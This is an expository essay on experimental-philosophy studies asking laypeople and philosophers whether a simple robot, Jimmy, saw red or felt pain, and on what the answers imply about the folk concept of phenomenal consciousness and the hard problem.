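# Jimmy the robot: why people say a robot sees red but cannot feel pain

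## What did the experiment ask, and what did people answer?

Laypeople, meaning people with little or no training in philosophy or the study of consciousness, tend to say that a simple robot called Jimmy saw red but deny that it felt pain. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported this finding in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010). Philosophers who read the same stories about Jimmy tended to deny that it saw red or felt pain. The work belongs to experimental philosophy, a field that uses surveys and experiments to find out what people think about questions on which philosophers have usually consulted their own intuitions. The paper challenged the common assumption that anyone who has experiences already grasps, at least implicitly, what philosophers mean by "consciousness".

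They mean phenomenal consciousness, the property a mental state has when there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing a ripe tomato and feeling the pain of a stubbed toe both have this property. Sytsma explains in *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness* that the concept covers perceptual experiences such as seeing red, bodily sensations such as pain and nausea, and felt emotions such as happiness. Philosophers typically contrast these states with beliefs and desires. Someone can believe for years that Paris is the capital of France without the belief feeling like anything.

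Phenomenal consciousness raises what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem. His paper *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* describes it as the question of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. A neuroscientist might one day explain completely how a brain tells red from green, sorts objects by colour and produces the words "that one is red". Chalmers argues, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, that explaining all such functions, or things the brain does, may still leave open why any experience accompanies them.

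The hard problem arises only if phenomenal consciousness exists, and many writers think its existence is too obvious to need an argument. Among Sytsma's examples, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar begins a book on the subject by mentioning the "phenomenological obviousness" of conscious experience, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey holds that every person knows privately what consciousness is, and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman writes that "we all know what consciousness is". Such statements would be much less convincing if people had to study the philosophy of mind before they could notice phenomenal consciousness.

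Nobody disputes that a potato chip's salty taste is obvious to the person eating it. Sytsma argues that phenomenal consciousness is obvious only if it is also obvious that the saltiness is a quality of the eater's mental state. Tasting salt, seeing red and feeling pain are supposed to have this kind of quality in common. Whether laypeople see things that way is an empirical question.

### How to test for a concept without a name

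Researchers cannot ask people directly about phenomenal consciousness, because ordinary speech has no word for it. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, searched a large database of conversations between children or adolescents and their caregivers. The children used "hurt" 4,348 times and "angry" 718 times. They used "conscious" once, when a nine-year-old read out a story about a sick rabbit. When adults say that a boxer was knocked unconscious, they mean that the boxer was no longer awake and responsive. Researchers therefore ask about familiar states such as pain, anger and seeing a colour, and check whether the answers fall into the groups that a philosopher would expect.

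In the first well-known study of this question, in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about the fictional Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about what Acme believed, wanted, knew, intended or had decided averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences about states that philosophers count as phenomenally conscious averaged lower, from 4.7 for experiencing great joy down to 2.1 for vividly imagining a purple square. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged only 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that laypeople have the concept of phenomenal consciousness but don't apply it to groups.

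Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, offered a more mundane explanation. A corporation has no face or body, so it cannot smile with joy or wince in pain, and people may balk at "feeling excruciating pain" for the same reason that they balk at other things only an individual can do. They asked university students to rate sentences about plain behaviour. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" averaged 6.7, while "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. The gap between the two sorts of behaviour was about as large as the gap between the two sorts of mental state, even though people don't need a concept of phenomenal consciousness to tell the behaviours apart.

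Knobe and Prinz found that people were quite willing to say that an enchanted chair could feel happy or sad (5.6, against 1.8 for Acme), so a human body is evidently not required. But this does little to answer Sytsma and Machery's objection that Acme is not an individual that behaves like one, because the chair in the story does behave like an individual. It thinks, plans and complains when its requests go wrong.

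To fix this, they proposed that future experiments compare agents whose descriptions match in function and behaviour. A simple robot suits this comparison because a story can have it do exactly what a person does. Philosophers could also be expected to regard such a robot as having no experiences at all.

### Jimmy, Timmy and the red box

Sytsma and Machery ran the first study in their 2010 paper online, with laypeople and philosophers. Participants read a vignette, a short story followed by a question, about either Jimmy the robot or a man called Timmy. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* reprints a slightly revised version in full. In that version, Jimmy is "a relatively simple robot built at a state university" with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and Timmy is a normal undergraduate. A picture accompanies each description.

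Michał Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, sets out the steps of the original. The agent has to find a red box among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door. From there the story takes one of two courses:

- The agent moves the red box successfully. The question is whether Jimmy (or Timmy) saw red.
- The red box gives the agent an electric shock, and the agent does not try to move it again. The question is whether Jimmy (or Timmy) felt pain.

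Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

The experiment used four vignettes, pairing each of two agents, Jimmy and Timmy, with each of two states, seeing red and feeling pain. Timmy is the control. If readers doubted that even he saw red or felt pain, the fault would lie in the story, and a low score for Jimmy would mean little. Because Jimmy and Timmy do the same things, a difference between their scores has to come from what readers think a robot is. The corporation study had gone wrong on this point. The most important comparison is between Jimmy's scores for seeing red and for feeling pain.

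Laypeople gave Jimmy an average rating of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. Philosophers gave it an average of 3.48 for seeing red. They also did not say that it felt pain, but they said that Timmy both saw red and felt pain. We would expect these answers from people who think that seeing red and feeling pain are the same kind of state and that a simple robot has no states of that kind.

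The philosophers' average of 3.48 is about half a point below "not sure", so as a group they leaned only slightly towards denying that Jimmy saw red. The laypeople's 5.15 is also closer to "not sure" than to "clearly yes". But the two lay averages are 2.61 points apart on a scale that spans six. Laypeople leaned towards saying that Jimmy saw red, and leaned further towards denying that he felt pain. Sytsma and Machery went on to test smells and emotions, and proposed that laypeople sort mental states by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for the one who has it.

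### From the robot to the hard problem

The argument that Sytsma and Machery built on this result can be laid out in five steps.

1. If the existence of phenomenal consciousness is obvious to anyone who has experiences, then laypeople recognise it too, and they classify mental states in roughly the way that philosophers do.
2. People who classify mental states in that way will treat the standard examples alike. Whatever they say about a simple robot seeing red, they will also say about it feeling pain.
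3. Laypeople say that Jimmy saw red and deny that it felt pain.
4. So the existence of phenomenal consciousness is not obvious simply from having experiences.
5. Its supposed obviousness is a common reason for believing that phenomenal consciousness exists, and therefore that there is a hard problem. That reason is now weaker.

Sytsma believes that there is no such thing as phenomenal consciousness, but he does not claim that a survey can prove it. He aims to rebut the reply that denying it is obviously absurd, and he leaves other arguments for phenomenal consciousness to be dealt with separately. A philosopher who believes in it could accept the first four steps and say that noticing it takes practice, as hearing the inner voices in choral music does. That position is coherent, but its holder can no longer treat doubters as denying what everybody can see, and has to argue for the hard problem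 on other grounds.

The prediction in the second premise depends on an unstated assumption, that people who have the philosophers' concept will think a simple robot has no experiences of any kind. Someone could have the full concept and still think that Jimmy's camera gives it real visual experience while nothing in its metal body could hurt. That person would answer just as the laypeople did. The philosophers' answers lend the assumption some support, since they certainly had the concept and they treated seeing red and feeling pain alike. But they had also read a good deal about robots and minds, and a layperson might share their concept without sharing their opinion of robots.

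The third premise has drawn more criticism. According to the ambiguity objection, laypeople took "saw red" to mean only that Jimmy picked up and used information about colour. If so, their answers don't show whether they have the concept. In *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, Sytsma (2018) calls this the most prominent response to the work and describes the 2010 evidence as preliminary.

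### Repeating the study

The XPhi Replicability Project, in which 20 research teams repeated 40 studies from experimental philosophy, included the Jimmy study. About 70 per cent of the 40 studies replicated. Wyrwa reports that laypeople were again more likely than philosophers to say that Jimmy saw red. This confirms the difference between the two groups, but the argument also depends on laypeople treating seeing red differently from feeling pain, which this result does not show by itself.

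Sytsma and Ozdemir's cross-cultural study, *No Problem* (2019), is the better evidence for that separation. They kept the 2010 design and added conditions with a different verb. According to Wyrwa's summary, laypeople again tended to say that the robot saw red and were again reluctant to say that it felt pain.

Sytsma and Machery had meanwhile changed the colour. In the revised vignette, the robot has to fetch a blue box on the first day, and again on three more days with the boxes in a different order. Sytsma reports that most participants said Jimmy saw blue. The answer therefore does not depend on the phrase "to see red", which is also an English idiom for losing one's temper.

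### Quick answers and considered ones

In 2012 Brian Talbot, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, Boulder, argued that ordinary people's judgments about Jimmy were the wrong kind of evidence, even if the result was perfectly repeatable. He relied on psychologists' distinction between two ways of thinking. System One is fast and automatic, and produces an answer before a person has considered the matter. System Two is slow and deliberate, and can override the first answer. Talbot argued that the judgments about Jimmy most probably came from System One, which would produce the same judgments whether or not people had phenomenal consciousness. If so, the judgments cannot reveal what people would find obvious if they attended to their own experience. Someone might immediately say that the robot sees, then think about what seeing is like and change their mind.

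In *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) replied in part with three new studies, all using the blue box. Two of them used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems by the psychologist Shane Frederick, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but the tempting one is ten. People who get such problems right have presumably stopped to check their first thought.

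In the first study Sytsma describes, participants answered the question about Jimmy and then took the test. Most said that Jimmy saw blue, and their answers did not correlate with their test scores, so the more reflective participants were no more likely to deny that he did. In the second study, participants took the test first, on the theory that working through it would put reflective people in a careful frame of mind. Most people who solved at least one of its three problems still said that Jimmy saw blue. The third study used a very poor printout of the vignette, because earlier research had found that people think more carefully about text that is hard to read. Most participants again said that Jimmy saw blue.

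These checks concern only sight, which is reasonable because laypeople and philosophers already agreed that Jimmy felt no pain. Reflection could bring the two groups together only by leading laypeople to stop saying that Jimmy saw red. The measures of reflection are rougher than the design. One correct answer out of three is a lenient standard for calling someone reflective. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, point out that scores on the test also depend on arithmetic skill and that many regular survey participants have seen the questions before. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that a poor score may come from rational processes. Any of these problems could obscure a real relation between reflection and the answers about Jimmy, though it would be surprising if three different methods all missed a large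 one.

Sytsma also concedes that the new studies do not show how the 2010 participants reached their answers. They may have answered quickly and given the same answers they would have reached by thinking carefully. He therefore concludes only tentatively that the original answers were reflective. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols, who dispute the 2010 findings on other grounds, also suspect that the answers were reflective, since people filling in a survey have time to think before they choose a number.

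For Talbot's purposes, it hardly matters which of the two happened, as long as careful thought leads to the same answer. A narrower worry, that none of the three studies asked people to attend to how blue looks to them, is harder to dismiss. A person can think carefully about whether a machine with a camera sees a blue box without ever doing that. Talbot did not give way. His answer, *The irrelevance of dispositions and difficulty to intuitions about the "hard problem" of consciousness*, appeared in the same issue of *Consciousness and Cognition* as the reply.

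## Does the result show that laypeople lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness?

The ambiguity objection is that "saw red" can be read in two ways. On the phenomenal reading, it means that Jimmy had a visual experience of red. On the informational reading, it means only that Jimmy registered the colour, which it clearly did in the story. If laypeople gave "saw red" the informational reading and "felt pain" the phenomenal one, they could have the philosophers' concept, think that no robot has experiences, and still say that Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain.

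Chalmers thinks we should expect the split. He pointed out in 1996 that ordinary words for mental states have both readings, and that "pain" is more likely than "see" to suggest the phenomenal one. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, give the example of a butterfly, which can see the yellowness of something, though they doubt that it has any experiences. Philosophers, who use seeing red as a stock example of conscious experience, would naturally read the question about Jimmy phenomenally.

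Sytsma and Machery had anticipated the objection. They replied that if "saw red" had two readings, some participants would take it one way and some the other, and the answers would divide roughly evenly between yes and no. In fact most people said yes. But the reply assumes that nothing in the story favours either reading, and context usually settles how people take an ambiguous word. When a story says that an angler sat on the bank, for example, readers take "bank" to mean the riverside. Jimmy's story is about finding a box by its colour, and McLaughlin and Rose argue that it invites a reading on which seeing requires no experience. If nearly everyone took it that way, most would answer yes, as they did.

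The participants' own comments are better evidence. The 2010 questionnaire asked people to explain their answers, and Sytsma reports that few, if any, said they meant that Jimmy was processing information. But people rarely spell out which sense of a common word they have in mind, so the lack of such comments is only weak evidence.

### "Saw", "detected" or "identified"

Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested the objection by giving people other ways to describe what Jimmy did. They suspected that participants in the 2010 study had wanted to acknowledge that Jimmy told the boxes apart, and could do so only by saying it "saw red". In their version the target box was green, and participants selected every statement that seemed right from a list: the agent detected green, saw green, located the green box, identified the green box, or moved the red box. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the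 statement about the red box, since that showed they had not read carefully. Of the rest, 7 of 25 (28 per cent) said that Jimmy saw green, against 16 of 28 (57 per cent) for Timmy.

Sytsma found the figures for Timmy hard to believe. Barely half the participants said that a man who had just picked out a green box saw green, and exactly half said that he detected it. Something about the questionnaire was evidently keeping people from accepting statements they would otherwise have accepted. Sytsma ran four studies to find the cause, keeping most of the earlier changes each time he made a new one.

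Sytsma first repeated the study with a larger sample of only laypeople, because the original sample was small and had not excluded people with philosophical training. Next he changed "saw blue" and "detected blue" to "saw the blue box" and "detected the blue box", since people may reject a statement about seeing a bare colour just because it sounds odd beside one about locating a box. In the third study, he moved "saw", which had come just after "detected", to the top of the list and "detected" to fourth place. People who took the two words to mean the same thing, and suspected a trick, might choose only the one that came first. Finally, at Nichols's suggestion, he removed "detected" to see what people would do without the closest alternative to "saw".

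| Study | Main change | Participants, both agents | Said that Jimmy saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | (original list) | 53 | 28% |
| Sytsma, study 1 | More people, laypeople only | 90 | 42% |
| Sytsma, study 2 | "Saw the blue box" | 100 | Slightly over half |
| Sytsma, study 3 | "Saw" at the top of the list | 85 | A larger majority |
| Sytsma, study 4 | No "detected" | 127 | 69% |

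The last percentage is 44 people out of 64, which follows from the test statistic that Sytsma reports. The rise from 28 to 42 per cent could be chance, and we cannot tell from the design how much each change contributed. But the trend is clear enough to show that the original list lowered the percentages. Most laypeople will say that Jimmy saw the box even when they can also say that the robot located and identified it.

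This weakens the ambiguity objection less than it might seem to, because choosing "saw" alongside "identified" doesn't show what participants meant by "saw". In worrying about the order of the list, Sytsma even assumes that people may treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms here, and in his third study roughly equal shares of participants chose each for Jimmy. A smoke alarm detects smoke, but few people would say it experiences smoke. If "saw" meant about the same as "detected", participants were giving it the informational reading.

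The figures for Timmy suggest that this can't be the whole explanation either. In Sytsma's first study, 67.5 per cent of participants said that Timmy saw blue, while 42 per cent said that Jimmy did. If participants had understood "saw" in a purely informational sense, the two figures should have been similar, since Timmy and Jimmy do the same things with the same boxes. Some participants evidently thought that seeing involves more than that.

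### Asking about experience more directly

Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, argued that asking whether a robot sees red may make sense only if people already think robots can have experiences. He therefore distinguished being an "experiencer" from being in a particular experiential state. To explain the idea, he told participants that human beings have an "inner life" and that there is something it is like to be one of us, whereas thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines have no inner life even though they monitor conditions around them and respond (quoted in Wyrwa).

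Peressini concluded that laypeople do recognise the felt qualities of experience but, unlike many philosophers, regard them as physical. Liu (2023), in *X-Phi and the challenge from ad hoc concepts*, describes one of Peressini's tests. Peressini asked participants whether a medical procedure could remove a person's inner experience and leave the brain unaffected, and most did not think it possible. People who answer this way may well have a concept of inner experience, even though they don't believe it could be removed without affecting the brain.

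Wyrwa objects that Peressini measured how people used a concept his instructions had just taught them. This is a good objection, because the instructions state that a machine can monitor its surroundings without experiencing anything, and the Jimmy study was meant to test whether laypeople make that distinction on their own. Still, if people can use the distinction after reading one paragraph about it, it can't be very foreign to them.

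McLaughlin and Rose avoided teaching participants a definition. They told them about a company that makes robots of silicon and steel to imitate newborn babies, koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps. Nobody could tell the robot baby from a real one, even by watching it for a whole day. Participants then read, for example, that a bee stings both a real baby and its robot double, and rated whether each feels pain. Other questions concerned an itch, warmth and pressure. The 81 people who passed the comprehension questions were far more willing to attribute these sensations to the living things than to the robots. More of them attributed the sensations even to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby. In a second study with 170 people, those who solved all three problems on the Cognitive Reflection Test were generally less willing than the others to attribute feelings to the robots.

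If laypeople thought of pain as whatever makes a creature cry out, they should have said that the robot baby felt it. So they seem to have a concept of pain that goes beyond behaviour, as one would expect if they read "felt pain" in the phenomenal sense. But the answers fit equally well with a belief that only living tissue can feel, and someone could believe that without classing pain together with seeing a red box. McLaughlin and Rose asked only about bodily sensations, so their results cannot show how laypeople classify seeing.

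Sytsma and Ozdemir added conditions to the 2010 design in which they asked whether the robot or the human "experienced red" or "experienced pain". Philosophers often use the word "experience" to explain phenomenal consciousness, so asking whether Jimmy "experienced red" should bring the phenomenal reading to mind even if "saw red" does not. Laypeople tended to say that the robot experienced red, but were reluctant to say that it experienced pain. Liu notes that the pattern was weaker than in 2010. This is at least compatible with the ambiguity objection, since the new verb may have moved some people towards the phenomenal reading.

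The strength of this reply depends on what people ordinarily mean by "experience", and Sytsma himself helped produce evidence that weakens it. In *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer studied how people use the word in large collections of text. They found that outside academic work it mostly refers to public events or to knowledge and its sources, as when a job requires five years' experience. Liu points out that "experience red" can mean to encounter the colour red, which Jimmy did. Chalmers had likewise replied, in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, that even "experiencing red" is less likely than "feeling pain" to make people think of phenomenal consciousness.

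The same finding helps Sytsma's case in another way. Philosophers who believe that everyone has the concept of phenomenal consciousness expect ordinary language to have a word for it, and the usual candidate in English is "experience". If people mostly use that word for other things, there is one less reason to think they have the concept. This evidence is hardly conclusive, because people can have a concept without a word for it.

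### One general concept or many particular ones

The Jimmy result does not by itself show that laypeople lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness, because nobody has established how they interpreted "saw red". Even if they lack the philosophers' general concept, which covers every kind of experience, they might still have concepts of particular experiences, such as what pain feels like or what red looks like. Liu compares this to knowing what triangles and squares are without having the general concept of a closed shape.

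Chalmers thinks that most people have the particular concepts, and he is neutral on whether they also have the general one. He can be neutral because the hard problem does not depend on the general concept. Someone can wonder why a certain process in the brain should hurt, or whether another person's red looks like their own green, without having any view about what pain and colour have in common. Philosophers who say that everyone knows what consciousness is can't be neutral so easily, because, as Wyrwa points out, they are talking about the general property. If laypeople have only the particular concepts, that claim is false, though people may still find the feel of a particular pain obvious enough to raise the hard problem.

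Wyrwa doubts that the experiments have settled the matter even for the general concept, because they cover too few kinds of mental state. Besides being phenomenally conscious, seeing red and feeling pain both happen automatically and provide information that may matter for survival. He argues that to find out whether laypeople group states by what it is like to be in them, researchers would have to ask about everything philosophers put in the group, including emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, and also about mental states philosophers leave out. He checked 16 papers and found none that covered the full range.

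This argument works better against someone who claims to have found the concept than against Sytsma and Machery. A researcher needs many examples to show that people group all these states together, but only one clear exception to show that they don't. Wyrwa acknowledges that a person who calls an apple a mammal has shown that they lack the concept of a mammal. He answers that the questions about Jimmy are less direct, and that researchers have only assumed that laypeople take phrases such as "seeing red" to refer to conscious experiences. That is a serious difficulty, but it repeats the ambiguity objection. Testing more kinds of state would help mainly by making the answers depend less on any one phrase.

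### Concepts formed for the occasion

Liu explains why a questionnaire might fail to bring out a concept that people could easily grasp. Speakers often use a word in a sense it doesn't normally have, and listeners work out the new sense from the situation. If Meera watches John swinging on the monkey bars and says "John is such a gibbon", her friend understands that John is agile. Linguists call the new sense an ad hoc concept. If Meera said the same thing over the telephone without mentioning the monkey bars, her friend would probably have to ask what she meant.

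Liu argues that philosophers' talk of "what it is like" began in the same way. In everyday English, "what it is like to be poor" or "what Britain will be like in the future" can refer to effects of any kind. Philosophers mean only the way an experience feels to the person having it, and they rely on context to convey this. The best-known example is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson asks whether she learns anything when she first sees something red. Gregory and colleagues (2021) used a version in which Mary is colour-blind and has an operation, and a large majority said that she would learn what it is like to see red.

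Survey questions usually come without such a story, and participants can't ask what the researcher means. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), for example, asked people how typical it is of zombies that "there is something it is like to be such a being". More than half (54.6 per cent) chose the neutral midpoint, though participants were more willing to say that having conscious experiences was untypical of zombies. Fischer and Sytsma concluded that many had not understood the phrase as philosophers do. Liu agrees but finds this unsurprising, since in a large database of American English, "what it is like" occurs 934 times and "there is something it is like" only eight times, always in philosophical texts on consciousness.

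Liu's argument partly supports Sytsma, because people who have to work out a concept on the spot were not already using it to sort their mental states. But if a short story about Mary is enough for them to grasp the concept, phenomenal consciousness may still be obvious in the sense that anyone can recognise it once it is pointed out. Sytsma and Machery, however, report that in their experience ordinary people failed to understand the concept, or to take it seriously, even after a lengthy explanation. Their report is anecdotal, and the Mary study is better evidence, at least for the concept of what it is like to see red.

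### Do people find pain hard to explain?

Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, set aside the dispute about seeing red. He assumed that people can understand the concept of phenomenal consciousness, chose pain as the state most likely to bring it to mind, and asked whether they see a hard problem. In his first study, 58 people read about research linking pain to activity in a particular brain region, and about the chemical composition of water. About 81 per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain just is that activity. Average agreement on the explanation question was 4.38 out of 6 for both pain and water. A second study, with 64 people, varied how much of the research they read about. Agreement about pain stayed close to 80 per cent, although this time people accepted the statements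 about water more readily.

Díaz then rewrote the text to encourage doubt, describing pain as subjective and its relation to the brain as controversial for centuries. Agreement among 60 new participants fell to 47 per cent for the explanation and 57 per cent for the identity. Many of those who disagreed gave reasons that were more about brain science being unfinished than about pain, though the people who categorised these reasons often disagreed with one another. In the last study, 41 per cent of 119 people leaned towards seeing a problem and 48 per cent leaned the other way. People who thought the science poor or incomplete were more likely to see one. Habitually attending to one's own feelings made no detectable difference, but Díaz measured this with questions about emotions and relationships, which may be a poor measure of how closely someone attends to pain.

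These results matter even if the ambiguity objection is correct. Laypeople could understand that pain has a feel without finding that feel hard to explain, and most of Díaz's participants in the first two studies apparently didn't find it hard. But agreement dropped sharply after a change to the background text, which suggests that many had no settled opinion. Liu adds that brain activity might "explain" pain merely by causing it, which would leave the hard problem unsolved.

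People's answers also depend on which puzzle they are given. Most of those who read about the brain research agreed that it fully explained pain, while most of those who read about Mary said that she did not know what it is like to see red, despite all her knowledge of the physical facts. Many philosophers would find it difficult to accept both answers, but they came from different people in different studies, and nobody was asked to reconcile them.

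## Why would people grant a robot sight but not pain?

The ambiguity objection attributes the split to what people meant by "saw", while the other explanations attribute it to what people believe about pain, colours or robots. All of them were built to fit the same two answers about Jimmy, so the best way to choose between them is to ask people about other mental states. Questions about anger and smell, which philosophers also count as phenomenally conscious, have been the most useful so far.

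### States that feel good or bad

In 2010 Sytsma and Machery proposed that laypeople link subjective experience to valence. Pain is unpleasant, while looking at a red box is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant. People who think nothing can be pleasant or unpleasant for a simple robot will therefore deny that Jimmy felt pain, but they have no such reason to deny that it saw red.

The valence account also predicts that people will deny that Jimmy felt anger, and participants in the second study of the 2010 paper tended to deny it. This is weak support because almost everyone has heard that robots have no emotions, and participants could have been repeating that idea without thinking about valence. Sytsma later wrote that the same idea had helped shape the account.

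Smell makes a better test, because smells can be pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. If laypeople treat smelling as just a way of picking up information, they should give the same answer whatever the robot smells. If they care about valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, they should be more willing to say that a robot can smell something neutral. Sytsma and Machery asked about bananas, vomit and a chemical with no familiar smell. As Reuter summarises the result, people were less willing to say that a robot could smell bananas or vomit than that it could smell the neutral substance.

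The valence account predicts this, but the smells also differed in familiarity. Everyone knows what vomit smells like, so a question about smelling it is likely to bring the experience to mind. When nobody can imagine a substance's smell, people may take "smelling" it to mean only detecting it, as a gas alarm would. Someone who favours the ambiguity objection could therefore have predicted the same answers.

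Sytsma (2013) gave up the valence account in *Revisiting the Valence Account*. He presented new evidence against it and replaced it with the naive account, which is about where people think colours and pains are. McLaughlin and Rose also found evidence against the valence account. People were reluctant to say that a robot baby felt even the pressure of a hand on its arm, which is hardly pleasant or unpleasant, so valence cannot be the only reason people hesitate to say that a robot feels something.

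### What people think the robot can do

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan disagreed with Sytsma and Machery's conclusion. They thought the answers about Jimmy are evidence of what people believe about Jimmy, but say little about how people classify experiences. In two experiments, they asked people whether a simple robot had certain experiences of smell and certain felt emotions. The answers depended on what people assumed about the robot's functions, and whether the state was pleasant or unpleasant made no difference.

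Jimmy has a camera and fetches boxes by colour, so seeing is plainly part of what it does. Most people probably assume that nobody builds a simple robot to suffer or lose its temper. If Buckwalter and Phelan are right, someone could share the philosophers' concept, hold these opinions about robots, and still say that Jimmy sees red but does not feel pain.

The pain story is a problem for the function account because it does seem to give Jimmy a use for pain. The box shocks the robot, and afterwards the robot avoids the box, which is much of what pain does for an animal. Participants still denied that Jimmy felt pain. Defenders of the account have to say that people attribute the robot's caution to something simpler, such as a sensor and a rule to avoid whatever triggers it. But they must then explain why people don't also attribute its success with the coloured boxes to a sensor and a rule.

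McLaughlin and Rose's robot babies, which behaved just like real ones, are less of a difficulty than they seem. Participants had read that the company made these robots to give teenagers realistic practice in looking after a baby, which requires a doll to cry convincingly but not to feel pain. They had also read that the robots contained silicon chips instead of neurons and were very different inside from real babies. So the study leaves open whether people would attribute feelings to a machine whose internal organisation matched a baby's, a question McLaughlin and Rose set aside.

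Reuter finds some consensus among researchers that an entity's physical make-up is central to whether people think it has conscious states, and names Phelan and Buckwalter as dissenters. Physical make-up is hard to separate from function in a short story, because readers who learn that something is made of steel will also draw conclusions about how it works.

### Red in the box, pain in the body

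According to the naive account, laypeople think of red as a quality of the box and of pain as a quality of the injured body. A person becomes aware of the red by seeing it and of the pain by feeling it. On this view, the pain of a stubbed toe is in the toe, whether or not the person is paying attention to it.

Both answers about Jimmy then follow from the rule that an agent can perceive a quality only if the quality is there. The box is red and Jimmy's camera is pointed at it, so people say that Jimmy sees red. They don't think that an electric shock puts any pain into a metal arm, so they deny that Jimmy feels pain. People can answer this way without having a concept of phenomenal consciousness or using "saw" in a special sense.

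The account depends on two claims about how people ordinarily think of colours and pains. The evidence on colours is mixed. Reuter describes a study in which Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols told participants that a human calls a ripe tomato red and an alien, seeing it in the same good light, calls it green. They asked whether one of them was right or whether there was no fact of the matter, and participants split 47 to 53 per cent. The share who said that one party was right was 69.1 per cent when the disagreement was about an object's shape and 27.5 per cent when it was about a taste. Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke criticised the method, and in the first of their own studies 72.3 per cent of participants gave answers that treated colour as belonging to the object.

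Zed Adams and Nat Hansen object that researchers have relied too much on tomatoes and similar objects, and that people might answer differently about rainbows or mirrors. They may well be right about the ordinary concept of colour in general, but the objection does little to weaken the naive account here, because Jimmy was looking at painted boxes and the account requires only that people think a box's colour is in the box.

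The claim about pain is the more surprising of the two, because most philosophers and pain scientists hold that to have a pain is to feel one, and many have assumed that everyone else agrees. The philosopher Christopher Hill, for instance, holds that a wounded soldier who feels no pain during a battle has no pain. Reuter and Sytsma gave laypeople a story in which injured soldiers show no sign of pain while fighting, deny feeling any, and report severe pain once the battle is over. Asked to choose, 70.2 per cent of participants said that the injured soldier "has pain but does not feel it" rather than that he has no pain. About two-thirds of participants also rejected the philosophers' view in nearly all of their other studies.

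If pains are in the body, it should also be possible to seem to feel one that isn't there. Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma described a woman named Jenny who has taken an antidepressant and suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. They asked whether she might merely have hallucinated the pain, and 65 per cent said this was possible.

Reuter found a similar distinction in everyday language. People tend to say they "feel" a mild pain but "have" a strong one. They talk about colours and smells in much the same way, saying how things appear when the impression is faint and how things are when it is strong. Sytsma and Reuter later found the same pattern in German, and a comparison of English and Korean speakers' answers about pain showed no major differences.

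These results show that many people are willing to separate a pain from the feeling of it, but not that they always do. The soldier in the story eventually feels severe pain, so someone could choose the majority answer while believing that a pain must be felt at some time, though not at every moment. Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, distinguish this moderate view from Reuter and Sytsma's stronger view that a pain need never be felt. The question about Jenny is also lenient, since participants only had to judge whether a hallucination is possible.

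Borg and colleagues argue that the ordinary concept of pain is "polyeidic", meaning that it contains many ideas, and that people move between its bodily and mental sides. On the bodily side, pain is a property of damage to the body, and it is still there when someone is too distracted to notice it. On the mental side, pain is a feeling that can occur without any damage and that a person's thoughts can make better or worse. Which side comes to mind may depend on the situation, and Borg and colleagues suspect that individuals also differ in which they favour. A question about a wounded soldier draws attention to the wound, while a question about whether Jimmy "felt pain" may draw attention to the feeling. People who say Jimmy felt no pain could therefore be denying that it has feelings, rather than that there is a pain in its arm.

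Even someone who accepts the purely bodily view can deny that Jimmy felt pain, either because there was no pain in the robot or because there was nobody to feel it. The naive account requires people to deny it for the first reason. Researchers could test this more directly by asking whether there was a pain in Jimmy's arm before asking whether Jimmy felt it.

The naive account also doesn't explain why people think Jimmy has no pain. If pain is a quality of damaged bodies, Jimmy should be able to have it, because his body can be damaged. Presumably people believe that only living bodies can have pains, as McLaughlin and Rose's results suggest. But that belief would be enough to explain their answer about pain, wherever they thought pains were located. The naive account is more distinctive in its explanation of sight, because it shows how people can say that a robot "sees" in the same sense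 that a person does.

The account that Sytsma now prefers explains less about anger, which laypeople and philosophers alike regard as a state of mind and not as a quality of a body or an object. For smells, its prediction depends on whether people think of odours as they think of colours or as they think of tastes. If they think the stench of vomit is in the air, they should say that a robot with the right sensor can smell it. The reluctance to say so that Sytsma and Machery found in 2010 would then be hard for the account to explain. The reluctance is easier to understand if people think that odours depend on the person smelling them, as most of Cohen and Nichols's participants seemed to think about tastes.

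### Capacities that go together

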